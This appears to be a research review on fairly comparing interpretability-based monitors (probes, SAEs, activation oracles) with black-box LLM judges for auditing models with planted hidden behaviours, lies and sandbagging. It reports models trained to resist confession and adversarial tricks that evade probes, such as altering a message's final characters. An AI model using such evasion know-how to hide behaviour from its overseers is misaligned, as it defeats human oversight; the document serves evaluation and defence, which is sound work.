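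The comparison is lopsided as a matched-information test. The SAE tool accepted no requests from the agent and returned features from 50 fixed, generic prompts, which the logit lens also used. Petri ran 106 scenarios three times on each model, for up to 15 turns each, and passed on the 50 conversations it scored as most concerning or bizarre. An auditor that gets conversations selected from about 318 has far more chances to find a hidden behaviour than one that gets features from 50 prompts.

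Petri is a poor example of an unfair advantage, though, because the agent did worse with it than without it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that most of Petri's default scenarios give the model a chance to commit sabotage, which has little to do with the hidden behaviours. Agents that read Petri's summaries also questioned the model about a third as often as agents that had only chat.

The scaffolded tools are much better evidence for the objection. Having a separate model write the prompts raised text completion from about 35% to 58% without changing access to the audited model, so the gain came from better search. The SAE did not get the same help, because the agent could steer the scaffolded prompts with a hint but could not request SAE features on them. We therefore can't tell from the ranking whether SAE features contain less information or came from less useful prompts. A matched-information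 version would generate one set of prompts, then give one agent the model's responses and another agent the same responses plus their SAE features.

For one behaviour, disparaging AI regulation, the agent investigating the document-trained model succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE, and 15 with scaffolded prefilling or text completion. This suggests that the SAE features contained a useful lead even with generic prompts, but a user could have got a better one by prompting more widely.

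Another imbalance favoured the internal tools. The training against confession used prompts and prefilled answers that had previously extracted confessions, so it hardened the models against black-box methods in particular. The researchers did not train the models to resist SAEs or steering. This makes the scaffolded tools' success more impressive, but on the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

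The design has a good practical defence. Someone who hires an auditor wants to find the hidden behaviour and has no reason to care whether the auditor succeeded through better information or more prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that measuring an agent's success is closer to realistic deployment than testing the tool's output alone. They also found that agents often fail to use helpful output. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, the SAE returned features about the input format of programming contests, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Until agents improve, a tool like this is worth little to a buyer, however informative its output.

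The defence works for a practical test, but *AuditBench* does not give each tool equal resources either. The 25,000-token limit covered only what the agent wrote, not the tools' output, the audited model's responses or the computing inside each tool. One call to a scaffolded tool could use a hundred responses. *AuditBench* ranks particular tools as their designers built them, so it is weak evidence about the information in activations. Someone with a fixed budget would still need to know how much each tool uses.

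In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave an auditor 15 turns to find a planted bias in a model that answered medical questions, and counted each request to an internal tool as two turns. The auditor could prompt the model and read its reasoning throughout, because anyone with access to activations could almost certainly do that too. All three internal tools helped to uncover a bias about the patient's race, but for a bias about age, steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The choice of two turns is arbitrary. The tools might look better if each request used one turn, or useless if it used five, so reporting results for several values would be more informative.

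### Adding the signal to the same monitor

A nested comparison runs the same predictor with and without the internal signal. Parrack and colleagues use this design for deception probes and call the improvement the "black-to-white performance boost". Their monitor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged whether a model's response was deceptive. In the internal-access condition, it also received a probe's scores and could reason about them.

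The probe came from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on its own test sets. The five datasets in the nested comparison included one with a trading assistant that lies about insider trading, one with a model that deliberately underperforms on questions about dangerous knowledge, and one that mixes a deceptive claim with many honest ones.

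The probe's scores generally improved the monitor, and Parrack and colleagues describe the boosts as "weak but encouraging". The exception was a dataset of programming answers with hidden backdoors, on which the monitor did better when it ignored the probe. The best way to use the probe alone was to average its score over the whole response, which gave a mean AUROC of 0.94 and caught 97% of deceptive responses at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms on control data. These impressive figures measure the probe's own performance, not how much it improves the monitor. They would be the same whether the monitor alone had an AUROC of 0.60 or 0.95.

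The backdoor result is consistent with the inequality from *Pando*, because an ideal predictor would ignore a misleading score but a language model may rely on it. Honesty steering hurt the agent in *AuditBench* for a similar reason, because steered models often made false confessions, which the agent then investigated. A boost therefore depends on both the information in the signal and how well the monitor uses it. Fitting a weighted average of the monitor's and probe's scores on separate data helps distinguish the two, because a useless score should get a weight close to zero.

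Part of a boost can also come from the labelled examples used to train the probe, which the monitor never received, rather than from the activations. A researcher can control for this by training a text classifier on the same examples and giving the monitor that classifier's score instead of the probe's. Only improvement beyond that control is evidence that access to activations helps.

*Would this change your answer?* reports a nested comparison on behaviours that nobody planted. Opus 4.8 read a transcript from a target model and estimated the probability that a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to one internal tool: an SAE, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) or a natural-language autoencoder (which writes a description of an activation).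 None of the tools improved on the transcript alone for either of the two main target models. The result was similar with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor.

This comparison excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations. The researchers had labelled each claim by running the model on the edited prompt, so an agent that could edit the prompt would reproduce the labels, and one that could change the activations might come close. Interventions also give the interpretability side extra runs of the model under new conditions, so a study that allows them needs to give the black-box side extra runs too. A test built on edited prompts can't do that without revealing the answers.

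### Where new information can come from

A language model's activations follow from its weights and the text up to that point, including any words it has already written. If *θ* stands for the weights and *x* for the text, then

*h* = *g*(*θ*, *x*)

where *g* is ordinary arithmetic. Someone who already has *x* can therefore learn nothing from *h* except what it reveals about *θ*. A description of *h* may restate part of the text, or it may reveal something the model has learned. If a language model writes the description, it may also contain facts that the writer learned in its own training, which say nothing about the model under study.

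For the access model, "the form has no signature" only restates the text, while "a missing signature counts strongly against approval" would give it information about the weights. Current tools seem to provide much more of the first kind of statement. In *Would this change your answer?*, the tools' outputs almost always described both the prompt feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour in question. But the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit did change the behaviour.

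A model's ordinary outputs also depend on its weights *θ*, so every black-box query provides some information about them. Internal access may provide that information more directly, but how large this advantage appears depends on how many queries the black-box baseline gets.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests whether descriptions of a model's activations contain anything beyond the input text. In a typical question, a model processes a passage that mentions a country, and a second model must name the country's currency from the first model's activations. The Patchscopes method inserts a single activation into the second model, while LIT trains the second model to answer questions about the activations of all the tokens. The input-only baseline gives a copy of the second model, without LIT's training, the original passage and the question but no activations.

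Averaged over six kinds of fact, the accuracies were:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Input only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the passage from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as LIT for most kinds of fact. So a description method could score well on these questions by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

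A better test needs facts that only the model under study has learned. The researchers fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food that doesn't exist. It learned the facts, but both description methods scored zero on all six attributes. In the reverse experiment, only the describing model had learned the facts. Faithful descriptions should have scored zero, since the activations came from a model that knew nothing about these people. Instead, the two methods' answers matched the biographies 12% to 50% of the time. Guessing may explain part of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the descriptions clearly went beyond what the model under study knew.

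These experiments used models with about eight billion parameters, and description tools that predate activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders. However, the controls need few resources and apply to any tool that produces sentences.

### An account of hidden resources

Access to internal signals often brings other advantages that a study does not list. Suppose both sides receive ten of the access model's decisions, and an analyst trains an SAE on activations from 100,000 further requests. Activations near the end of the network nearly determine the decision, so the SAE's features can reflect the outcomes of requests that the judge has never received. The judge would need those requests and the model's decisions on them to have equal information. *Pando* avoided this leak by not retuning its SAEs to the fine-tuned copies.

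The judge should also get any knowledge of the mechanism that the other side has, such as which fields a decision could depend on. Some methods need a second model for comparison. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a black-box method that amplifies differences between the output scores of a fine-tuned model and those of a reference model. The method doesn't read activations, but an auditor who has only the fine-tuned model can't use it.

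A simple remedy is to list everything each side received. The table does this for the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained and the Claude monitor that Parrack and colleagues compared it with. The description of the probe's training examples comes from *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026).

| Resource | Deception probe | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Responses about simple facts, labelled by whether the instructions called for honesty | None used to fit it |
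| Counterfactual pairs | Responses under opposite instructions, honest and dishonest | None |
| Known mechanism | None, but it assumes that a weighted sum of activations tracks deception | None, but it has general knowledge of how people deceive |
| SAE training data | None, because it uses raw activations | None |
| Other training | Whatever the audited model learned, through its activations | Its developer's training data, which may include published deception tests |
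| Data for setting the threshold | Chats unrelated to deception | The same chats, if the false-alarm rates are to match |
| Extra forward passes | None if the operator saved the activations, otherwise one pass over the transcript | One run of a separate model, including any reasoning it writes |
| Chain of thought | Activations can reflect any reasoning written before them | Only the reasoning that the researcher includes |

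The imbalance in labelled pairs is the easiest to fix. A researcher can put some of the pairs in the judge's prompt or fine-tune the judge on all of them. The judge should also receive any written reasoning that the probe's activations could reflect.

The difference in other training is harder to remove. One option is to use the audited model itself as the judge, so that both sides draw on the same weights. *Would this change your answer?* found no sign that models can report on their own workings better than an outsider can, an advantage that would give the black-box side a kind of internal access. The study trained two models to predict how prompt edits would affect themselves and each other, and the two were equally accurate at predicting either model's behaviour.

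A matched-cost test requires a price for each entry, and the result depends on how often the company will use the predictor. Suppose the probe costs $2,000 to build and almost nothing to run, while the judge needs no preparation and costs one cent per response. If they are equally accurate, the probe becomes cheaper after 200,000 responses.

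## How does unequal tuning change the winner?

Much of the effort of building a predictor goes into trying different versions of it. Even when a probe and a judge receive the same requests and decisions, a researcher may try a hundred versions of one and a single version of the other. Readers may never learn this, because a paper can report the best version without mentioning the other 99.

### What each side can tune

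The table lists the main settings for a probe and an LLM judge that look for dishonest replies.

| Method | Setting | Examples of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Layer | Read activations a quarter or half of the way through the network |
| Probe | Token position | Read the last token of the request or the tokens of the reply |
| Probe | Pooling | Average over the tokens or take the highest score |
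| Probe | Regularization | Penalize large weights weakly or strongly during fitting |
| Probe | Training data | Fit to the model's own lies or to pairs of scripted statements |
| Probe | Follow-up question | Ask "Did you respond truthfully?" and read the activations there |
| Judge | Prompt | Ask whether the reply is false, misleading or both |
| Judge | Examples | Show no labelled transcripts or a dozen |
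| Judge | Judge model | Use a model with 9 billion parameters or a much larger one |
| Judge | Answer order | Offer "honest" as option A or as option B |
| Judge | Decomposition | Ask one question, or list the claims first and then check them |
| Judge | Fine-tuning | Train the judge on labelled transcripts or only prompt it |

A researcher who has saved the activations can try most of the probe settings with little compute. Eighty layers, three pooling methods and five regularization strengths give 1,200 probes. Each new judge prompt requires another run of a language model over the validation set, the data used to compare settings. A researcher can therefore easily give probes more tries than judge prompts without meaning to favour probes.

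A probe's performance can depend heavily on its layer and training data. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with a dataset in which the model falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The same training recipe gave an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Training the layer-40 probe on the model's own lies instead of scripted pairs raised its average AUROC over five datasets from 0.778 to 0.878.

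Other settings, such as the kind of probe, hardly matter. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), four kinds of probe had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91 across eight models with hidden goals. Asking the models whether they had been truthful also gave 0.91.

### The best of many tries

Suppose a probe and a judge are equally good. Across settings, each one's AUROC is normally distributed with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A researcher tries one setting for the judge and 100 for the probe.

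The chance that all 100 probes score below some value is the chance that one probe does, raised to the power of 100. The best probe therefore has an even chance of exceeding the value that a single probe stays below 99.3% of the time, since 0.993 to the power of 100 is about 0.5. On a bell curve, that value is about 2.46 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.049 AUROC. The average score of the best probe is slightly higher. In general,

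expected best of *n* = mean + *e*ₙ × standard deviation

where *e*ₙ depends only on the number of tries.

| Tries | *e*ₙ | Average gain over a single try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.050 |

Although the methods are equally good, the probe leads by 0.050 on average when the researcher tries only one judge. Trying ten judges lowers the expected lead to 0.019, and the first few tries reduce it the most.

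The formula assumes independent tries. Probes on neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, so 100 of them may count as only 10 or 20 independent tries.

### Better settings and lucky scores

A setting can have a high validation score because it is better, or because it happens to suit the particular transcripts in the validation set. Let *s*² be the variance in scores due to real differences between settings, and *v*² the variance due to chance. When a researcher picks the setting with the best validation score, the part of the gain that remains on new data from the same source is, on average,

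lasting gain = apparent gain × *s*² / (*s*² + *v*²)

If chance accounts for half of the variance, the best of 100 probes appears to gain 0.050 but gains only 0.025 on new data. If chance accounts for all of the variance, the gain disappears on new data.

Chance can easily matter this much. With 200 lies and 200 honest replies, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.016. If this error were independent for each setting, it would explain 64% of the variance in the example, and only 0.018 of the 0.050 would last. In practice the settings are scored on the same transcripts, so they share some of the error, and their ranking is more reliable than this calculation implies. A researcher can estimate *s*² by scoring every setting on two separate validation sets. Settings that are really better tend to do well on both, so the covariance between the two scores estimates the real variance.

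Noise can't plausibly explain the difference between 0.109 and 0.936 in the layer example. But when Al Zami and colleagues compared four sets of role-play questions for building another detector, the results were within 0.003 of each other. They had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.005 as ties and use the larger set, so this small gap didn't determine their choice.

A fresh test set removes only the part of the gain that came from luck. If the best of 100 probes really is 0.025 better than an average probe, it will still beat an untuned judge on new data. The company with the access model could benefit from using that probe, but the result would not show that probes are better than judges, because nobody looked for the best judge.

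### Choosing settings before the shift

Under distribution shift, a setting can be truly better on the old data and worse on the new data. The researcher can't use the new data to choose settings, because a user would have to pick them before the shift happened. Choosing a layer by its score on the shifted test set gives the method information it would not have in practice.

Al Zami and colleagues report a case in which unequal tuning could have produced a large false lead. They built a lie detector from the difference between a model's average activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. On Qwen2.5-72B, this detector scored below chance at the middle layer, which they had chosen in advance, while an ordinary probe averaged 0.559 on datasets it had not been trained on. The new detector reached 0.852 at a later layer, which they found only by looking at the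 test results, but the ordinary probe did about as well there. Comparing the new detector at its best layer with the ordinary probe at the middle layer would have shown a lead of 0.29, all of it due to the choice of layer.

Image classification researchers faced this problem earlier. In domain generalization, a network trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and then has to classify a kind it has not seen, such as sketches. By 2020 there were dozens of specialized algorithms, but researchers tuned them in different ways or did not explain how they chose the settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with empirical risk minimization (ERM), which simply minimizes the average error on all the training images.

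Every algorithm got 20 randomly chosen settings for each test domain. The researchers ran the whole study three times with new random choices, so that a lucky search would not decide the result, and trained 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings:

- Hold out some images from every training domain, and choose the setting that does best on them. For the access model, this means holding out some of last year's requests from every department.
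- Leave out one training domain at a time, and choose the setting that does best on the missing domains. The company would fit the predictor to all departments except one and test it on that one.
- Choose the setting that does best on images from the test domain. This "oracle" uses data that would not be available in practice, and the paper does not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over seven datasets and separately for one of them, Colored MNIST. In that dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading clue to its label. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is an algorithm meant to ignore such clues.

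| How the setting was chosen | ERM | Best rival | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training images | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Left-out training domains | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain (oracle) | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No rival beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the three rules. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where the paper makes that comparison, including PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. The choice of rule could still change the ranking. IRM trailed ERM by a point on average with held-out training images, but led by 0.3 points with the oracle because its score on Colored MNIST jumped. Tuning IRM with the oracle and ERM without it would have given IRM an 18-point lead on that dataset.

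Tuning was not the only reason ERM caught up. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the larger network, stronger data augmentation (training on cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images) and, on one dataset, more training data also contributed. They accept that rivals might beat ERM with similar improvements, but the rivals in their study had them and performed about as well as ERM.

Choosing settings on left-out domains did worse than choosing them on held-out random images, even though leaving out a whole domain seems closer to a real shift. About four fifths of ERM's drop in performance came from Colored MNIST, so this is weak evidence against using left-out domains on other datasets. More generally, the paper recommends that an algorithm come with its own method for choosing settings, and treats it as incomplete without one. For a probe, this would mean publishing a rule such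 as "use the middle layer" or "use the layer that does best on a left-out department" along with the training recipe.

An expanded version of the study with fourteen algorithms again found none that beat ERM by more than a point. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, then tried to explain why ERM does so well under distribution shift. Later methods adopted the testing procedure, including *Model Ratatouille* (2022), which averages the weights of many fine-tuned networks. *Model Ratatouille* kept the 20 trials and the held-out training images but drew its settings from milder ranges than the original study. It took its scores for ERM and the best older alternative from that study, which had tuned them over the original ranges. Two methods can therefore have the same number of trials but different chances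 of finding a good setting.

The same problem affects judges. Anthropic fine-tuned language models to detect lies, then tested them on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds, but the fine-tuned detectors reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, and prompting a larger model often worked better. A researcher who compared judges only on familiar lies could easily have picked a fine-tuned one and then underestimated how well a black-box method can detect new kinds of lie.

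### Aletheia's Quest

EleutherAI built its lie-detection judge for Aletheia's Quest, a competition that in July 2026 gave researchers a month to improve on supplied baselines of both kinds, with a $50,000 prize pool. Nine separate teams created the datasets in advance, according to the organizers' announcement, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). The call for those teams, Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, offered each a $10,000 stipend and up to $15,000 more for delivering an agreed dataset. A reply counted as a lie if the model stated something it believed to be false. Its beliefs were established from its consistent answers in other contexts, including ones without pressure to lie.

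According to EleutherAI, which entered both tracks, black-box entries could read the transcript, question the suspect model and use a fixed judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. White-box entries could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities. Each entry had 30 minutes to process a dataset of 400 transcripts and could not use the internet. The suspects were versions of three models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including copies fine-tuned to lie in different styles. Teams could submit an entry every half hour and see its score on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The AUROCs below are averages over the three models.

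| Entry | Access | Iris | Notus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied LLM judge | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Best supplied probe | Internal | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI's judge | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's white-box entry | Internal | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The supplied judge beat the best supplied probe by 0.114, but when both sides were tuned, EleutherAI's white-box entry, which had internal access, beat its judge by 0.019. Tuning only one side would have produced a large win for that side. EleutherAI's tuned judge beat the best supplied probe by 0.282, and its white-box entry beat the supplied judge by 0.187.

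Almost all of the judge's improvement came on Notus, where the supplied judge had been close to chance. EleutherAI split the judge's work into four runs. In the first, the judge answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. In the second, it rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual claims without evaluating them. In the last two, it decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the options in opposite orders to cancel any preference for either position.

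The white-box entry contains this whole black-box method. It adds two signals:

- The suspect model reads its own conversation, presented as an audit of someone else, and answers whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The entry compares the probabilities of "no" and "yes" and gives the result the same weight as the judge's score.
- A linear probe contributes only when the transcript includes tool use and the judge finds no factual claims to check.

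The 0.019 is therefore what the two signals together added on the validation data. It does not show that a probe can beat a judge. The first signal needs no activations, and a black-box entry could approximate it by asking the suspect the same question repeatedly, if the time limit allowed. On Notus with the largest model, Nemotron, the white-box entry scored slightly lower than the judge alone (0.905 against 0.923).

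The first signal also shows how much the wording of a question can matter. A supplied self-evaluation baseline had a mean AUROC of only 0.513. Asking a model to judge its own conversation as if another model had written it worked very well for Qwen 3.5 27B, but this did not transfer to the other two model families.

The competition's results probably understate the value of internal access. EleutherAI's two researchers tried about 290 detector modules, but the judge worked so well that they saw no sense in developing a separate white-box method. They trained just over ten linear probes, most of them built from a difference between average activations. Looking back, they think several specialized probes would have worked better than one general probe.

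The rule about the judge limited the black-box teams. In the first week, a team called yy submitted a black-box entry with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies) of 0.90, higher than any white-box entry that week. The organizers disqualified it because it used a stronger judge than the rules allowed. EleutherAI's final white-box entry scored 0.890, so the black-box track might have finished ahead if teams could have used any judge.

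On the last day, a team from Groningen called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on both leaderboards. It scored roughly 0.97 on the white-box track and 0.95 on the black-box track, again a gap of about 0.02. SAIN used a fine-tuned model, a single forward pass and extensive prompting, and its entry took about 15 minutes to run.

### The hidden test

The final ranking used ten hidden datasets, which also tested how well a month of tuning on Iris and Notus carried over to new lies. Al Zami and colleagues compared their detectors with the 30 published entries on eight of the ten, using a procedure they had fixed in advance. The top white-box entry averaged 0.868 on these eight, well below the best validation scores, though the drop may reflect harder datasets as well as settings that suited only the validation data. The winning method had the suspect model judge its own transcript, so it too relied on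 asking the model a question.

Al Zami and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the standard scripted pairs, reading the middle layer and using none of the competition's data for tuning. It averaged 0.784, which would have ranked fifth. This suggests that many teams spent a month on changes that did not help with new kinds of lie, or made their entries worse.

Two details of the set-up may have weakened the white-box entries. First, the competition's starter kit dropped the suspect's reasoning tokens. When Al Zami and colleagues kept them, their main detector's score rose from 0.657 to 0.758, which moved it from 16th place to 7th. Second, they could not determine whether the official system applied the fine-tuned weights when it read activations from the Qwen models. If it didn't, the probes were applied to a model that had not been trained to lie in the relevant way.

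You can't reliably tell what an entry used even from the name of its track. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* reads layer 23 of the fixed judge and averages the activations over the last 16 tokens. The judge received only the text of the conversation, so this entry used no internal information from the suspect. Its success or failure would be evidence about how to train a judge, but not about how useful access to the suspect's activations is.

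### Equal budgets, curves and rival teams

The simplest remedy is to give both sides the same number of tries. *Pando* partly does this by using the same prompts for every method. However, Zhong and colleagues tested 18 variants and reported the best from each family of methods. If a family has four variants whose accuracies vary with a standard deviation of one point, picking the best adds about one point. That is too small to explain relevance patching's 4.7-point lead over the sample-only baseline, but it could matter for its 0.2-point lead over tree_vote with unfaithful explanations. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest gains beyond the gradient methods, so the methods with internal access were probably already close to the best these tools could achieve.

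The same number of tries can take different amounts of effort. Testing another probe on saved activations may take a second, while testing another judge prompt on 400 transcripts may take half an hour. A limit on computing time would then favour the probe, but if tries are limited instead, the judge benefits. Neither limit accounts for a researcher's ideas. For example, someone could have tried a hundred rewordings of the original prompt without finding EleutherAI's four-step judge.

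A curve of performance against the number of tries is more informative than a result at one budget. A researcher who has tested 100 settings can repeatedly draw ten of them at random, pick the one with the best validation score and record its test score. The average estimates what someone with ten tries would have achieved. Suppose the judge's settings average 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.01, while the probe's average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and all the differences are real:

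| Tries per method | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.840 |
| 5 | 0.847 | 0.852 |
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.855 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.865 |

The judge wins if each side gets up to six tries, and the probe wins with seven or more. A paper that tested only one number of tries could accurately report either result, depending on the number it chose. The company should choose the judge if it can't test many settings, or if it has no validation data that resemble the requests it expects.

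Researchers also tend to put more thought into the method they invented, and having separate teams that each try to win solves this problem. Aletheia's Quest only partly separated the teams, because its leading teams competed on both tracks and could build a white-box entry by adding to a black-box one. The number of teams matters too, because each team is another try at the best score. If 15 teams enter one track and five enter the other, the first track's winner has an advantage even if every team is equally good.

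Competitors also optimize whatever the rules reward. EIN Presswire's *Fairness or folly?* (2026) reports that the top two teams in a deepfake detection contest got nearly perfect fairness scores by labelling every image fake. Hidden data can prevent some other forms of gaming. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, open until the end of November 2026, asked teams to predict whether AI systems had answered benchmark questions correctly. It ran their code on unreleased responses. But teams received a result for each submission, so they could still choose the entry that scored best on the hidden data. A final test on another set of responses would remove that advantage.

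EleutherAI suggests running future competitions in rounds of about two weeks and publishing the winning methods after each round. This could also make the comparison between white-box and black-box access much cleaner. The first round would allow only black-box entries, and every team would start the second round with the best judge from the first. Half of the teams could then add internal signals to that judge while the other half kept improving it without them, with the same time and prize money for both groups.

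## Which distribution shift should the test use?

The organizers of such a competition would still have to choose how the test data should differ from the data used to fit the predictor. Next year the access model might receive requests with more typing errors, requests in Spanish, or requests from employees who have learned which phrases get approved. A method can predict accurately under one of these changes and fail under another, so the choice of shift can decide which method wins.

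### Six kinds of shift

A useful shift keeps something fixed, because otherwise we would have no reason to expect a predictor to work after the shift. The table sorts shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. The last column gives the hypothesis about the network's internals that each shift tests.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Example for the access model | Hypothesis about the internals |
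|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The meaning | Typing errors | The activations reflect the meaning more than the spelling |
| Language | The problem and its answer | Requests in Spanish | The network represents the property in the same way in every language |
| Task or benchmark | The property to predict | Requests for building passes | One representation of the property serves many tasks |
| Source of the behaviour | The kind of behaviour | The model lies to please a user, not because of an instruction | The representation is the same whatever the reason |
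| Model | The inputs | A new version of the model | Different networks organize the information alike |
| An adversary's response | The adversary's aim | Employees reword bad requests until the monitor misses them | Nobody can hide the signal and still achieve the aim |

Seemingly harmless changes in wording can affect a probe that reads a single token. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested a probe that detects malicious prompts from the activations at the end of the user's message. When they added common typing errors, about three characters per message, the AUROC barely fell, from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

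A typing error strongly changes the activations at its own token, but the effect shrinks to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activations there cut the probe's performance loss from 12 points to 0.6, so the probe had failed mainly because of where it read the activations. Leaving a whole dataset out of the training data did far more damage, reducing the AUROC of five kinds of probe to between 0.81 and 0.92 without any typing errors.

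Changing the task or benchmark often hurts probes more than it hurts a simple baseline. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict the quality of a model's answers and tested them under progressively larger shifts. Their score measures how much the quality of the remaining answers rises as you discard the ones the predictor rates lowest. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance.

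For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 in distribution. It scored 0.46 when trained on a range of other datasets, and 0.32 when trained on a single dataset for a different task. The baseline was the probability the model gave its own answer, which needs no training data and so scored 0.57 in every setting. The researchers compared eleven trained methods with this baseline on two models and four shifts. Only one result beat it, by 0.59 to 0.57, and that method also used the model's probabilities.

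The confidence baseline did no better than chance on long answers, where the trained methods also fell close to chance after most shifts. So confidence is a strong baseline only for some targets.

A probe can also fail to transfer even when the network has a common representation of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to five kinds of true and false statement, such as definitions, facts about the world and ethical claims. Probes fitted to one kind worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the data did well on every kind, so a shared direction exists and the narrower training data was not enough to find it.

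The joint probe was trained on every kind of lie in the test, so its success is an in-distribution result and doesn't show that it would detect a new kind. The best layer to read activations from may also change with the task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that directions separating true from false statements emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and later layers for reasoning tasks.

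If the test changes the model, a probe fitted to the first model's activations may not fit the second's, because the two sets of activations may differ in length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids this problem by representing each input as the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference inputs. Every model can process the same reference inputs, so a probe fitted to these angles in one model also accepts the angles from another.

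The transferred probes kept, on average, at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, but the loss varied widely between datasets. When the probes predicted the correct option for two-choice questions, their AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.959 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. A comparison under this shift should include an LLM judge, because it can read a new model's text without any such conversion.

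Adversarial shift differs from the other shifts because adversaries adapt their inputs to the predictor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lists adversarial inputs among the shifts that affect language models in production. Someone who knew that a probe read the end of the message could put an error there. David and colleagues found that replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the activations by 26 degrees, compared with about 35 degrees between two unrelated prompts. A judge might ignore the slash but be misled by a false explanation written to fool it. A fair test therefore gives attackers the same time and number of tries against each method, unlike the training against confession in *AuditBench*.

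### Causal localization, step by step

Huang and colleagues try to avoid accidental correlations by first finding the activations the model uses to reach its answer. If the model keeps using them after a shift, a predictor that reads only those activations should keep working.

The method starts with a person's hypothesis about how the model solves a task. For the access model, the hypothesis might be that the text of the request determines a variable, "signed" or "unsigned", which in turn determines the decision.

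Next, the analyst uses an interchange intervention to find where the network stores the variable. The analyst picks a base request with a signature, which the model approves, and a source request without one, which the model refuses. The analyst then reruns the base request, replacing some of its activations with the corresponding activations from the source request. If the model now refuses the base request, the replaced part controls the decision in the way the hypothesis predicts.

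The variable may not correspond to particular positions in the list of activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a set of directions that may each combine many positions. Let *h*₁ be the activations for the base request at one layer, *h*₂ those for the source, and *Q* a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one. *Q*ᵀ*Q* *h* is then the part of *h* that lies along those directions, and the intervention produces

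*h*′ = *h*₁ + *Q*ᵀ*Q* (*h*₂ − *h*₁)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the base is *h*₁ = (3, 5), the source is *h*₂ = (7, 1), and *Q* contains only the direction (1, 0). Then *h*′ = (7, 5), with the first number from the source and the second from the base.

For every pair, the hypothesis gives an answer *y*\* that the model should produce after the swap. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts *Q* to minimize

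loss(*Q*) = average over pairs of −log *P*(*y*\* | *h*′)

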